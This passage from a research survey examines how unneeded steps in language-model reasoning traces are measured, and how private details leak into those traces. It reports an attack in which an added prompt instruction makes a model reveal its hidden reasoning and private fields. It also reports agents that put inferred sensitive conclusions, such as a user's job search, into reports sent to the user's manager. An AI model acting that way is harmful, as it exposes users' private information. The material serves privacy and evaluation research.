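|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, DeepSeek-R1 answers | *How Much Thinking is Enough?* | Competition mathematics | 69% |
| Early stopping, GPT-4o-mini answers | *How Much Thinking is Enough?* | Competition mathematics | 58% |
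| Deleting one step at a time | *How Much Thinking is Enough?* | Competition mathematics | 92% |
| Shortest path | Li and colleagues | Mathematics, science, code and general reasoning | 78% |
| Human labels | Xue and colleagues | Code, in numbered steps | 5% |

The last two rows come from different problems, and the human labels come from a different kind of trace, so the 5% doesn't show that people are stricter than models about what to remove. But the first three rows all use the same problem set, and they range from 58% to 92%. The 92% counts each step that could be removed if all the others stayed, so it doesn't mean that someone could delete 92% of a trace.

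### Steps that can stand in for each other

When a trace derives the same result twice, each derivation looks unneeded because the other remains. Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge that their necessity score has this problem, and their results suggest that it matters in practice. The models kept 70% of their answers when the researchers scored every step once and removed the lowest-scoring half, and 79% when the researchers rechecked after each deletion. Rechecking helps because removing one of two interchangeable steps makes the other necessary.

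Zhao, Sun and colleagues designed a score for this case. They want to know which steps a model uses to compute its answer and which are decorative, meaning that they look like reasoning but have little effect on it. To test a step, they slightly change its numbers and measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps corrupted. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes:

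$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}|\big).$$

Suppose changing the second derivation doesn't affect the model's confidence when the first is intact, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 when the first is corrupted. The second derivation's score is then $(0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4$. A test that didn't corrupt the earlier steps would have given it zero. The first derivation can also get credit, because the researchers measure the model's confidence right after each step, before the second derivation appears.

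Even with this correction, most steps scored low. For a Qwen-2.5 model on competition mathematics, the average was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Many of the low-scoring steps may be decorative, but changing a number slightly is a weak test of a step whose contribution isn't numerical, and it can't test a step that contains no numbers, such as "The customer mentioned a divorce."

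A step can change from decorative to influential while its wording stays the same. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activity that affects whether they use a step. Pushing the activity along this direction could make a model follow an error in a step that it had previously ignored.

### Checks that find no errors

A model often checks its work after it has the right answer, and most of these methods treat such a check as unneeded. Early stopping places the check after the critical point. *CoTJudger* routes the path around any check that confirms an earlier step. In the worked example for the students, a verification checklist is the only non-essential step. The decorative-step scores are more mixed. About 12% of the self-checking steps from the Qwen-2.5 model and 21% of those from a Nemotron model scored below 0.005, so some checks evidently had almost no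 effect on the answer.

But nobody knows in advance which checks will find a mistake. Suppose a model miscounts the days in 10 out of 100 refund cases, and a recount catches every mistake. In the other 90 cases, the recount only confirms the first count, so it is informationally redundant. If a developer trained the model to skip recounts because 90% of them changed nothing, 10 customers would get a decision based on the wrong number of days.

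This doesn't justify every check, because Li and colleagues found that distilled models were especially likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one when they kept reasoning. To evaluate checks fairly, researchers would have to compare how often they correct mistakes with how often they introduce them, using traces with wrong answers as well as right ones. The early-stopping experiment used only correct traces, so it could not provide this comparison.

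A successful check may also be useful to a person reading the trace. A manager reviewing the refusal could have more confidence in a trace that counts the days twice, even though the second count doesn't change the decision.

### Steps that a model can skip and a person can't

In the early-stopping experiment, the share of steps counted as redundant depended heavily on which model read the partial trace. On competition mathematics, 91% of a Qwen3 reasoning model's steps were redundant when the model itself gave the answer, but only 31% were when GPT-4o-mini read the same partial traces. The Qwen3 model may have been finishing the solution internally or recognizing the problem. For all four models, the outside reader needed more of the trace on average than the model that wrote it.

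A person may need more of the trace than GPT-4o-mini did. The model had the question as well as the partial trace, and it can do a fair amount of mathematics without writing out the steps. The deletion and replacement studies also used models as readers. Xue and colleagues asked people whether each step advanced the solution, but not whether they could have reached the answer without it. A direct test would need to vary which steps people see and what they already know about the case, and record their decisions.

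### What each method would say about the refund

So whether a step is unneeded depends on the procedure as well as the reader. The procedure determines what happens to the other steps, which can stay as they are, disappear one by one or get rewritten. The methods could disagree even about the two five-word steps in the refund trace:

| Method | "The limit is 30 days" | "The customer mentioned a divorce" |
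|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, for a model that has the policy | Unneeded if the model is already right by step 3 | Unneeded here, but needed if it came first |
| Deletion, for a model that has the policy | Unneeded | Unneeded |
| Deletion, for a clerk who sees only the trace without "so refuse" | Needed | Unneeded |
| Replacement | Unneeded if the model finds another route | Unneeded |
| Shortest path | Needed | Needed, unless GPT-5 labels it irrelevant |
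| Human labels | Needed, unless the person calls it a restatement | Unneeded |

It is harder to decide whether the limit is needed, because only some readers already have the policy. A developer who judged the trace by the model's own critical point could penalize it for including the one fact that explains the decision to a customer.

There is much more agreement that the divorce step is unneeded. The two exceptions come from the step's position and the lack of shortcuts in the graph, not from a reader needing the information. The divorce step is therefore a better test of a score than a step that only some readers can do without. Researchers can create more such cases by inserting true but irrelevant statements into traces that are already sufficient, so they know which steps are unneeded before they compute any score.

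## Whether evaluators notice steps that are true but unneeded

Lee and Yu inserted unneeded steps into correct solutions and recorded which ones evaluators kept. They started with GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems with solutions written by people. In each of 7,473 solutions they altered one randomly chosen step in one of five ways, and they called the result RIV-GSM8K. In one of their examples, the original step is "Adults = 10 * 8 = 80", which works out what ten adults paid for tickets:

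- Duplication repeats the step word for word.
- Paraphrase repeats it in other words.
- Decomposition splits it into four smaller steps, the first of which only identifies the number of adults.
- Circular reasoning divides the 80 by 10 to get 8, then multiplies 8 by 10 to get 80 again.
- Irrelevant steps comment on the result, for example by remarking that the adults spent their money on tickets and not on refreshments.

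The irrelevant steps are the most like the mention of the divorce in the refund trace.

A program copied the duplicates, and GPT-4o wrote the other four kinds under instructions not to advance the solution. Lee and Yu checked 120 of GPT-4o's examples by hand, 30 of each kind. All 30 circular examples met their conditions, as did 29 of the irrelevant ones and 26 of the decompositions. Most of the four failed decompositions came from steps that were too simple to split.

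An ideal evaluator would reject every injected step except in the decomposed solutions. In those, the smaller steps replace the original step, so one of them contains the multiplication the solution needs. The 1,495 decomposed solutions contain 7,834 smaller steps, so an evaluator that kept one per solution would keep 19% of them.

### How many steps each evaluator kept

The step preservation rate is the share of steps that an evaluator keeps. Lee and Yu calculate it separately for the injected steps, where a low rate is good, and for the original steps around them, where a high rate is usually good. These are the results for five process reward models, with the range across the five kinds of solution in the last column:

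| Evaluator | Duplicates | Paraphrases | Decompositions | Circular steps | Irrelevant steps | Original steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 96.8% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 86.1% | 97.5% | 94–96% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 83.7% | 89.0% | 91.1% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 95–96% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 85.8% | 88.6% | 81.5% | 91.2% | 84.7% | 87–93% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 65.6% | 73.4% | 79.2% | 48.1% | 15.1% | 96–99% |
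| ReasonEval-34B | 77.8% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 37.6% | 3.3% | 91–96% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B kept 96.8% of the duplicates and 96.1% of the original steps in the same solutions, so its scores did not distinguish duplicates from original steps. ReasonEval-7B kept about 66% of the duplicates, even though its developers designed it to score each step for redundancy.

ReasonEval-34B kept only 3.3% of the irrelevant steps but 91.2% of the original steps around them. ReasonEval is therefore an exception to Lee and Yu's conclusion that evaluators of this sort are "essentially blind" to inefficiency as long as a step is true. Their conclusion does fairly describe the smaller Qwen model.

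ReasonEval may have rejected the irrelevant steps for a reason other than irrelevance. The remark about refreshments, for example, goes beyond anything the calculation supports, so an evaluator could reject it as unfounded. That explanation is less likely because the Qwen models check for errors and kept 90% to 97% of these steps. Style is harder to rule out, since GSM8K's own steps are often bare equations, while the irrelevant steps in the example are long sentences of commentary. "The customer mentioned a divorce" is as short and plain as the rest of the refund trace, so it might be harder to detect.

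The Qwen and ThinkPRM results confirm that a developer can't use a correctness score to find unneeded steps. Developers mostly train process reward models to find errors, and a copy of a correct step contains none. The results provide much less evidence about whether a model could find unneeded steps if it were trained to, or simply asked.

### A model with a redundancy score

ReasonEval shows what training can achieve. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, trained it on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in GPT-4's solutions to mathematics problems. The labels are positive for a correct step that contributes to the solution, neutral for a correct step that makes no progress, and negative for a wrong step. ReasonEval estimates the probability of each label and combines them into two scores:

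$$S_{\text{validity}} = p_{\text{positive}} + p_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad S_{\text{redundancy}} = p_{\text{neutral}}.$$

Suppose ReasonEval gives the divorce step a probability of 0.20 for positive, 0.75 for neutral and 0.05 for negative. The step then has a validity of 0.95 and a redundancy of 0.75, far above the 0.15 threshold Xia and colleagues use to flag a step. These scores separate a true but useless step from a wrong one, which a single utility grade does not do.

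ReasonEval's scores were much less accurate at detecting redundant steps than wrong ones. Xia and colleagues tested seven versions of ReasonEval, each built on a different language model, on 150 solutions with redundant steps and 150 without. The AUC for detecting individual redundant steps ranged from 0.67 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC for wrong steps, measured on a separate set of solutions, ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. Versions built on models that were better at mathematics tended to find more errors but were no better at finding redundancy.

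The redundancy test should have been easier in one respect, because its solutions came from the same collection as the training data. Xia and colleagues attribute the test's difficulty to the ambiguity of redundancy. The contrast with RIV-GSM8K also suggests that irrelevant steps written by GPT-4o are easier to notice than naturally occurring redundant steps.

They also asked GPT-4 to look for redundant steps. Its F1 score, averaged over redundant and other steps, was 54.2 out of 100, compared with 57.5 to 59.7 for the versions of ReasonEval. GPT-4 scored 61.0 for finding wrong steps.

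ReasonEval's definition of redundancy may not suit every reader, either. Xia and colleagues found that one family of models received high redundancy scores because its solutions often began by restating the problem. ReasonEval might likewise flag "The limit is 30 days", which restates the refund policy, along with the mention of the divorce. But a customer who sees only the trace needs to know the limit.

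### CAID's four signals

Lee and Yu propose a different kind of score, Context-Aware Information Density (CAID). It is a handcrafted metric that needs no training and no reference solution. It uses two small language models with 146 million parameters between them, one to produce embeddings and one to measure surprisal. For each step, CAID calculates four signals:

- Local similarity is the cosine similarity between the step and the one before it. CAID removes the step if this exceeds 0.85.
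- Goal alignment is the cosine similarity between the step and the question. CAID removes the step if this is below 0.25.
- Information density is the step's average surprisal divided by its length in tokens. Below 0.1, CAID marks the step for merging, which means that a language model rewrites it more compactly as part of a neighbouring step.
- Semantic delta measures how much the step changes the embedding of everything written so far. CAID marks the step for merging if the change is below a threshold that starts at about 0.03 and falls by 5% with each step.

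The formula for semantic delta is

$$\Delta_t = 1 - \cos\big(E(C_{t-1}),\, E(C_{t-1} \oplus S_t)\big),$$

where $S_t$ is the current step, $C_{t-1}$ is the text before it, $E$ produces an embedding, and $\oplus$ joins two texts.

The density signal heavily penalizes long steps because CAID divides average surprisal, which is already a per-token average, by the number of tokens again. A step with an average surprisal of 3 has a density of 0.15 if it is 20 tokens long and 0.075 if it is 40 tokens long, so CAID would mark only the longer one for merging. This could help with the long comments in RIV-GSM8K, but it would also penalize a long step that contains several necessary facts.

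CAID kept none of the duplicates. Its first signal makes this almost inevitable, because each copy comes directly after the original and identical steps have a similarity of 1. That signal would miss a copy three steps later, though semantic delta might still detect it.

### Comparing the gaps

CAID also kept only 48% to 58% of the original steps. An evaluator can reject many injected steps just by rejecting many steps of every kind, so a fairer comparison is the gap between the two preservation rates:

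$$\text{gap} = (\text{share of original steps kept}) - (\text{share of injected steps kept}).$$

An evaluator that rejected steps at random would have an expected gap of 0 however many it rejected, and one that separated the two kinds perfectly would have a gap of 1. Applied to Lee and Yu's results, this gives:

| Evaluator | Duplicates | Paraphrases | Decompositions | Circular steps | Irrelevant steps |
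|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAID | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

CAID is best at detecting repetition, but ReasonEval is far better at detecting irrelevance. Their average gaps across the five kinds are similar, at 0.45 for CAID and 0.42 and 0.41 for the two versions of ReasonEval. CAID uses a tiny fraction of the computation, but it isn't a general solution to the problem Lee and Yu describe, where evaluators fail to notice unneeded steps.

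They argue that the low preservation rate for original steps is not a fault, because human-written solutions are often wordier than necessary. Of the original steps that CAID didn't keep, it marked 98.5% for merging and only 1.5% for removal. In one of their examples, a step calculates "Child = 44/11 = 4" and the next step gives $4 as the price of each child's ticket. The second step adds no new number, but it explains that the 4 is the price of a ticket, which some readers might find useful.

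Merging also complicates the results for injected steps, because an irrelevant step that CAID marks for merging counts as detected even though the rewritten text may still contain the irrelevant fact. A merged refund trace could have fewer steps but still read "The limit is 30 days and the customer mentioned a divorce."

CAID might not flag the step about the divorce, because three of its four signals reward novelty in some form, and an irrelevant detail is often new. The step is short, so its density is probably high. It introduces a new subject, so it probably changes the embedding more than a comment that reuses the problem's own numbers and nouns. It also doesn't resemble the step before it. The fourth signal, goal alignment, might not catch it either, because the question contains the customer's message, which mentions the divorce. CAID could be more likely to flag "That is 45 days"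 or "The limit is 30 days", because those two steps are much more alike, even though the decision depends on both.

### Compressing traces with CAID

Lee and Yu tested whether the steps CAID flags are dispensable by using it to compress traces from Llama-3.1-8B. They removed or merged the flagged steps, left out the stated final answer, and had the model produce the answer again from the compressed trace. On GSM8K, this cut the number of tokens by 31% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, or about 12 of the 1,319 test problems.

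The same method cut tokens by 53% on a set of commonsense questions, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. It cut tokens by 44% on science questions, and accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

A model might recover the answer from almost any part of a trace, so Lee and Yu also deleted steps at random. They then tried process reward models in place of CAID, and versions of CAID that only deleted steps and never merged them. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

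| Change to the trace | Tokens removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82.0% |
| CAID, with removal and merging | 31.1% | 81.1% |
| Random deletion of 30% of steps | 21.4% | 76.9% |
| Random deletion of 50% of steps | 32.9% | 66.7% |
| Deletion of steps flagged by CAID's first three signals | 20.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in place of CAID, with merging | 5.9% | 83.0% |
| ThinkPRM-14B in place of CAID, with merging | 7.2% | 79.8% |

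Lee and Yu emphasize the comparison between full CAID and random deletion of half the steps, which removed about as many tokens but lowered accuracy by 15 points. The two methods differ both in how they choose steps and in what they do with them. In CAID, a language model rewrote most of the chosen steps and could preserve their content, while random deletion lost it. A closer control would have used the same rewriter to merge randomly chosen steps.

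The version that only deletes steps provides better evidence for CAID. It removed nearly as many tokens as random deletion of 30% of steps, and neither method rewrote any steps. Accuracy was 7.6 points higher than with random deletion and 2.5 points higher than with the full traces. The first three signals therefore find steps that the model can do without.

The fourth signal was a less safe basis for deleting steps. When Lee and Yu also deleted the steps with a low semantic delta, they removed 72.5% of all steps and accuracy fell to 76.7%. Some steps that barely change the embedding are evidently necessary. A subtraction may be one, since it reuses words and numbers already in the trace.

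The process reward models flagged few steps, so they removed little text. This agrees with their high preservation rates on RIV-GSM8K, but it doesn't show how they would compare with CAID if a stricter threshold made them remove as much text as CAID does.

The test also measures only which steps are necessary for a model that can redo missing arithmetic. Lee and Yu acknowledge that they checked only the answers, not how the model would have continued from a compressed trace.

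### Asking general-purpose models about redundancy

Lee and Yu's comparison doesn't include a general-purpose LLM judge instructed to look for unneeded steps, but Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested several in *PRMBench*. They had GPT-4o modify correct solutions from PRM800K. One category has 758 solutions containing redundant steps, which could be removed without affecting the solution's correctness. These solutions average 15.3 steps, 2.0 of them redundant. The judges gave each step one score for validity and another for redundancy.

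The same gap can be calculated from their results:

| Evaluator | Redundant steps kept | Other steps kept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 52.9% | 90.9% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 29.6% | 66.5% | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.7% | 82.2% | 0.36 |
| o1-mini | 58.5% | 90.4% | 0.32 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 74.9% | 94.0% | 0.19 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 74.7% | 85.3% | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 97.4% | 0.03 |

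The general-purpose models were clearly better than the process reward models, including ReasonEval, but they were still unreliable. GPT-4o caught 70% of the redundant steps but also flagged a third of the others. That averages about 1.4 correct flags and 4.5 false ones per solution, so a developer who deleted everything GPT-4o flagged would mostly delete steps that belonged there. Gemini wrongly flagged fewer steps, but it missed more than half of the redundant ones, and over half of its flags were still wrong.

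Song and colleagues tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on a smaller sample, with only about 48 solutions from this category, so the figures for those two models are less certain. All these models are nearly two years old or older, and current ones may do considerably better.

People did better than any of the models, though not perfectly. On Song and colleagues' overall score, which averages the F1 scores for redundant and other steps, human volunteers got 80.2, Gemini 68.5 and GPT-4o 57.0. The volunteers judged 50 solutions in this category. Some of their mistakes may be due to defects in the test, because other volunteers who checked a tenth of the benchmark found about 8% of the modifications incorrect or unreasonable.

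A second PRMBench category covers circular reasoning, where a solution loops back to an earlier step. ReasonEval-7B kept 86% of these circular steps and 90% of the other steps, a gap of 0.03. Its gap for circular steps on RIV-GSM8K was 0.49. Both test sets use GPT-4o to plant circular reasoning in mathematical solutions, yet ReasonEval distinguished the circular steps fairly well on RIV-GSM8K and almost not at all on PRMBench. A result for one planted kind of unneeded step may therefore be weak evidence about another version of the same kind, let alone about the steps that models write unprompted.

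Performance also varied by subject. ReasonEval-7B was trained on mathematical solutions, but its score for redundancy was 69 to 75 on a version of PRMBench with biology, chemistry and physics problems, compared with 61 in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored below 50 in all three sciences.

### Using several models to label steps

Some researchers already rely on LLM judges to label redundant steps. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write shorter traces and used three judges (o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ) to evaluate its traces on 500 mathematics problems. GPT-4o split each trace into steps, and each judge labelled every step as valid, faulty, an invalid reflection or redundant. The majority decided the label, and a person reviewed cases where the judges strongly disagreed.

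By this measure, training reduced redundant steps from 132 to 45. Part of the drop comes from shorter traces, since the average trace also shrank from 146 steps to 72. It is also unclear what the counts cover. They can't be averages per trace, because the original model's faulty, invalid and redundant steps add up to 358, more than the 146 steps in its average trace. If they are totals for all 500 problems, the judges called only a tiny share of the steps redundant. In tests that stop a trace early or delete its steps, the share is often above half.

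The judges may have missed some repetition. Their instructions define a redundant step as one that repeats earlier reasoning, adds nothing useful or elaborates unnecessarily, but each judge was given at most three steps before and three steps after the one it was grading. It therefore couldn't detect that a step repeated a calculation from ten steps earlier, or determine whether a detail that looked useless would matter ten steps later. Pan and colleagues don't report how often the judges' labels matched people's labels, so the comparison depends on judges whose accuracy at this task is unknown.

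*ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement only between models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each step in traces from two small reasoning models as necessary, redundant or uncertain. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.59 for one model's traces and 0.64 for the other's. Nie and colleagues used questions that the smaller model nearly always answered correctly. They avoided harder questions because exploratory steps can look redundant but still help the model reach the answer, which makes them difficult to label.

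They kept only the steps on which all three judges agreed. This removes many doubtful labels, but three models can agree because they share a bias. The instructions also settle some disputed cases in advance. For example, a check that finds no error usually counts as redundant, and so does a wrong step that brings no progress. The redundant category therefore mixes true but unneeded steps with wrong ones.

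Nie and colleagues used these labels to study attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. As each model wrote its final solution, its best head gave more attention to the necessary step than to the redundant one in 95% to 96% of pairs. Most heads did no better than chance, and choosing the best ones on the same data used to test them probably inflates the result a little.

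A separate test used the judges' labels only to choose which attention head to measure. On problems from a difficult US mathematics competition, Nie and colleagues deleted 30% of the steps from traces that had reached the correct answer. Deleting the steps that received the least attention made little difference to whether the model could solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts, while deleting those that received the most made success less likely. So the model's attention contains some information about which steps it needs, although one success in 32 attempts is a lenient standard.

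Under another rule in the labelling instructions, the judge should call a step uncertain if it is correct, relevant and new but not part of the main line of reasoning. A judge that considered the divorce relevant to the refund request could call that step uncertain. Nie and colleagues left uncertain steps out of their comparison of necessary and redundant ones.

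## Private details in reasoning and the detectors that miss them

The mention of the divorce in the refund trace is both private and unneeded, and a detector can look for either property. Privacy is usually easier to detect because most of the evidence is in the words themselves, while whether the detail is needed depends on the shop's policy. If the shop gave extra time to customers with family problems, the mention of the divorce would be necessary but still private.

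### Personal data in traces despite instructions

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can keep personal data out of their traces. The test used 20 invented user profiles, each with 26 fields such as name, age and health conditions, and eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. Each of the 4,160 prompts gave the model a profile and a situation and asked for one field, which the model could share or withhold. The model had instructions to write placeholders in its trace instead of the real data.

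They tested 13 open-weight models, including eight reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, four smaller Llama and Qwen models distilled from it, QwQ-32B, s1-32B and s1.1-32B. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5.4% of its traces, and the other seven reasoning models did so in about 1% or fewer. Real data from the profile appeared in 19% of s1-32B's traces, 78% of s1.1-32B's, and 49% to 55% of the traces from each of the other six. Both s1 models come from the same base model, so the way developers train a model to reason evidently has a large effect on how often real data appears in its traces.

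In most of these leaks, the model simply repeated a private detail. When Green and colleagues classified 100 leaking traces by hand, about three-quarters of the labels were for recalling a single field, as in "The user's age is 34." A model booking a restaurant table can refuse to share the user's age without writing it down.

However, the 19% to 78% figures count any profile field that appears in a trace, including fields the model was right to share, so they don't measure whether the data was unneeded. The separate scores for answers come closer to measuring need because they use labels that mark which fields are appropriate to share in each situation.

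Those answer scores can be misleading about the traces. When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the answers' privacy score improved by 9.9 percentage points on average, but the share of traces with at least one private field rose by 12.4 points. Hiding the trace from users gives limited protection, because an attacker can make the model repeat its reasoning by adding an instruction to the prompt. In 24.7% of cases, this attack revealed at least one field that a similar attack on the system prompt did not.

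### What it costs to remove private data

Green and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to edit the trace. They let each model finish reasoning, used GPT-4o-mini to replace every personal detail it found with a placeholder, and had the model answer from the edited trace. The answers' privacy score rose by 3.1 points on average, but the proportion of appropriate fields that the models shared fell by 8.1 points.

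This doesn't show that unneeded details are useful, because the edit also removed details that the answer required, such as the age that a model should give when booking a medical appointment. A follow-up paper, *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026), offers some support for this explanation. It applied the same kind of edit to six small models on two tests, using labels that marked the private text. In one test, the model must reveal a secret to anyone who gives the right password, so the placeholders cover what the answer must contain. Success fell by 5 to 11 percentage points for five of the six models. In the other test, which used ordinary conversations that contained private details, the edit changed the average quality grade by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale.

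Puerto and colleagues also tried training the models to follow instructions about their traces, using examples with no privacy content. On the password test, Qwen3-14B's privacy score for traces rose from 12% to 90%, although the smallest model's score fell slightly. All six models became much less accurate at mathematics, with Qwen3-14B falling from 45% to 28%. Hiding personal details can hardly explain that loss, and Puerto and colleagues suspect that their small training set contributed to it. They detected leaks by searching for the exact private text, so they would have missed paraphrases. The search also didn't show whether a model had written out a password to check it or for no reason.

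The loss of usefulness may be avoidable. In *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) report that prompting and fine-tuning both substantially reduced personal data with little loss of usefulness. They found that prompting worked best for the strongest models, while weaker ones needed fine-tuning.

### Five detectors and no overall winner

Another option is to run a detector on the trace before anyone sees it. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) compared five detectors on output from six models. They gave each model 11 types of invented personal data, from names and job titles to credit card numbers, and then asked for it back. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average leak rate from 52.3% to 86.3%.

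The detection rules matched patterns, such as an "@" for an email address. The word-frequency classifier was trained on 2,220 texts, half of them with the personal data removed. GLiNER2, a small named-entity model, finds phrases that refer to people, companies and other kinds of entities. The two LLM judges were o4-mini and Claude Opus.

Ahrend and colleagues also calculated a risk-weighted score:

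$$F_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k F_{1,k}}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $F_{1,k}$ combines how many leaks of type $k$ the detector catches with how often its alarms are right. The weight $w_k$ is 1 for mild types such as job titles, 3 for medium ones such as phone numbers, and 9 for credit card and social security numbers. These are the averages over the six models:

| Detector | Recall (share of leaks caught) | Risk-weighted score | Private tokens left, as a share of the output |
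|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 41% | 0.63 | 2.48% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 32% | 0.31 | 1.17% |
| GLiNER2 | 56% | 0.84 | 0.10% |
| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 0.68 | 2.01% |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | 0.74 | 0.23% |

Claude Opus caught the most leaks, but GLiNER2 was better at catching the most dangerous ones. The two types with a weight of 9 make up almost half of the risk-weighted score (18 of 37 units). The rules did fairly well on that score despite their low recall, because card numbers have a recognizable format. They had no patterns for names, sex, job titles or company names.

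The best detector also depended on which model wrote the text. By the risk-weighted score, the Opus judge was nearly perfect on Llama 3.3 and Mixtral and best on Qwen3. GLiNER2 was best on o3 and on Claude Opus's own output. On DeepSeek-R1, the rules scored highest, at 0.64, and the Opus judge scored 0.26.

Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning alters personal data in ways that detectors miss. That seems doubtful, because the study counted only verbatim repetitions as leaks, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and simple pattern matching worked best on this model. Rare leaks may explain part of the result. With step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-R1 revealed a credit card number in only one of 100 runs, yet card numbers account for about a quarter of a detector's score. If the detectors were tested on those same runs, missing that one number could have lowered a detector's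 score by up to 0.24.

The last column of the table needs to be read with similar care, because it is a share of all tokens in the output. A single mention of a divorce makes up 3% of a 32-word trace and less than 0.02% of a 6,000-word one, but the disclosure is the same. Padding a trace would therefore improve its score on this measure without removing anything private.

The experiment measured whether detectors recognize private data, not whether they recognize unneeded data. The prompts asked for the personal detail, so a model could not answer without it. In the refund trace, the detectors could easily miss the unneeded detail and flag the needed one. None of the 11 types covers marital status, so they might miss the mention of the divorce. The rule for dates of birth matches slashes or month names, so it could flag "1 March", which the decision depends on.

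### Conclusions that appear only in the trace

A model can infer private information that isn't written in any of its sources. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report from a bank statement, a calendar, a contact list and a search history. A restaurant charge matches a lunch with a recruiter from a competitor, and the user has searched for "non-compete validity". The assistant concludes that the user may be looking for a job and includes this in a report to the user's manager.

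Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 tasks of this kind. In each one, two to five tool outputs contain facts the task requires, along with fragments that reveal a sensitive conclusion only when combined. The task doesn't require that conclusion. With reasoning disabled, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6% of their answers.

They then enabled reasoning for four of the models (Qwen3-32B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash) and checked each trace as well as its answer. These are the results for the 4,000 pairs:

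| | Conclusion in the answer | Conclusion not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion in the trace | 2,855 | 440 |
| Conclusion not in the trace | 402 | 303 |

A developer who checked only the answers would have approved 743 outputs, but 59% of those had a trace that contained the sensitive conclusion. Checking only the traces would have worked about as badly, since 402 of the 705 outputs with clean traces disclosed the conclusion in the answer.

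Unlike the detector experiment, this study measured unneeded information, because Qiao and colleagues designed each task so that the model could complete it without the conclusion. The design also made detection easier, because the LLM judges that checked for leaks had a known conclusion to look for. People agreed with the judges' verdicts on completion and leakage about 90% of the time. In ordinary use, a detector would have to infer the conclusion from the combined tool outputs and then decide whether the task requires it. Searching for private text wouldn't help, because no tool output contains the conclusion.

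Telling the models to include only what the task required helped a little. With reasoning enabled, the share of answers that disclosed the conclusion fell from 81.4% to 69.8%. The tasks are artificial, so these rates don't show how often such leaks occur in normal use.

### Testing whether a private detail is needed

The most direct way to find out whether a task needs a detail is to remove it and try the task again. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, did this with personal details in users' prompts. They started with the most heavily censored version of each prompt and restored details until the model's response was good enough. On everyday requests to GPT-5, 85.7% of the details could be removed and another 8.6% could be made vaguer. With the tiny model Qwen2.5-0.5B, only 19.3% could be removed. Here too, whether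 a detail is needed depends on the reader, although it is equally private whichever model receives it.

Zhou and colleagues then asked the models to predict, without trial and error, which details a task needed. The models mostly kept too much, often replacing a detail with a vaguer version when they could have deleted it. A model can evidently do a task without a detail and still fail to predict that the detail is unneeded.

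People also find this difficult. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) compared how well LLM judges and people could tell whether an assistant's response made proper use of what it knew about the user. Of 40 responses that used information that should not have applied, the four judges with published results caught between 32.5% and 70%, and two people caught 50% and 62.5%. The judge that caught 70% also wrongly flagged 26% of the good responses, compared with 4% and 7% for the people. Highlighting the relevant parts of the user's history helped the judges only slightly. When the judges saw a good and a bad response side by side, they chose correctly 89% of the time, but when they scored the responses separately, the good one got the higher score in only 63% of pairs.

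Labels for what a task needs can also be wrong. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.5, generating labels for an existing privacy test, marked "I have had zero days of absenteeism since becoming sober" as necessary for an employee to tell a performance review committee. The attendance record may well be relevant, but the employee could mention it without disclosing an addiction. A scorer that relied on this label would penalize the more careful answer.

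Recent models still protect recognizable secrets better than other personal information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on office tasks that could be completed without disclosing any protected data. The agents disclosed 17.1% of the credit card details but 84.7% of the personal preferences. The most careful agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, leaked some protected data in 32.5% of tasks. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked data. The study examined what the agents sent or wrote in other programs, not their traces.

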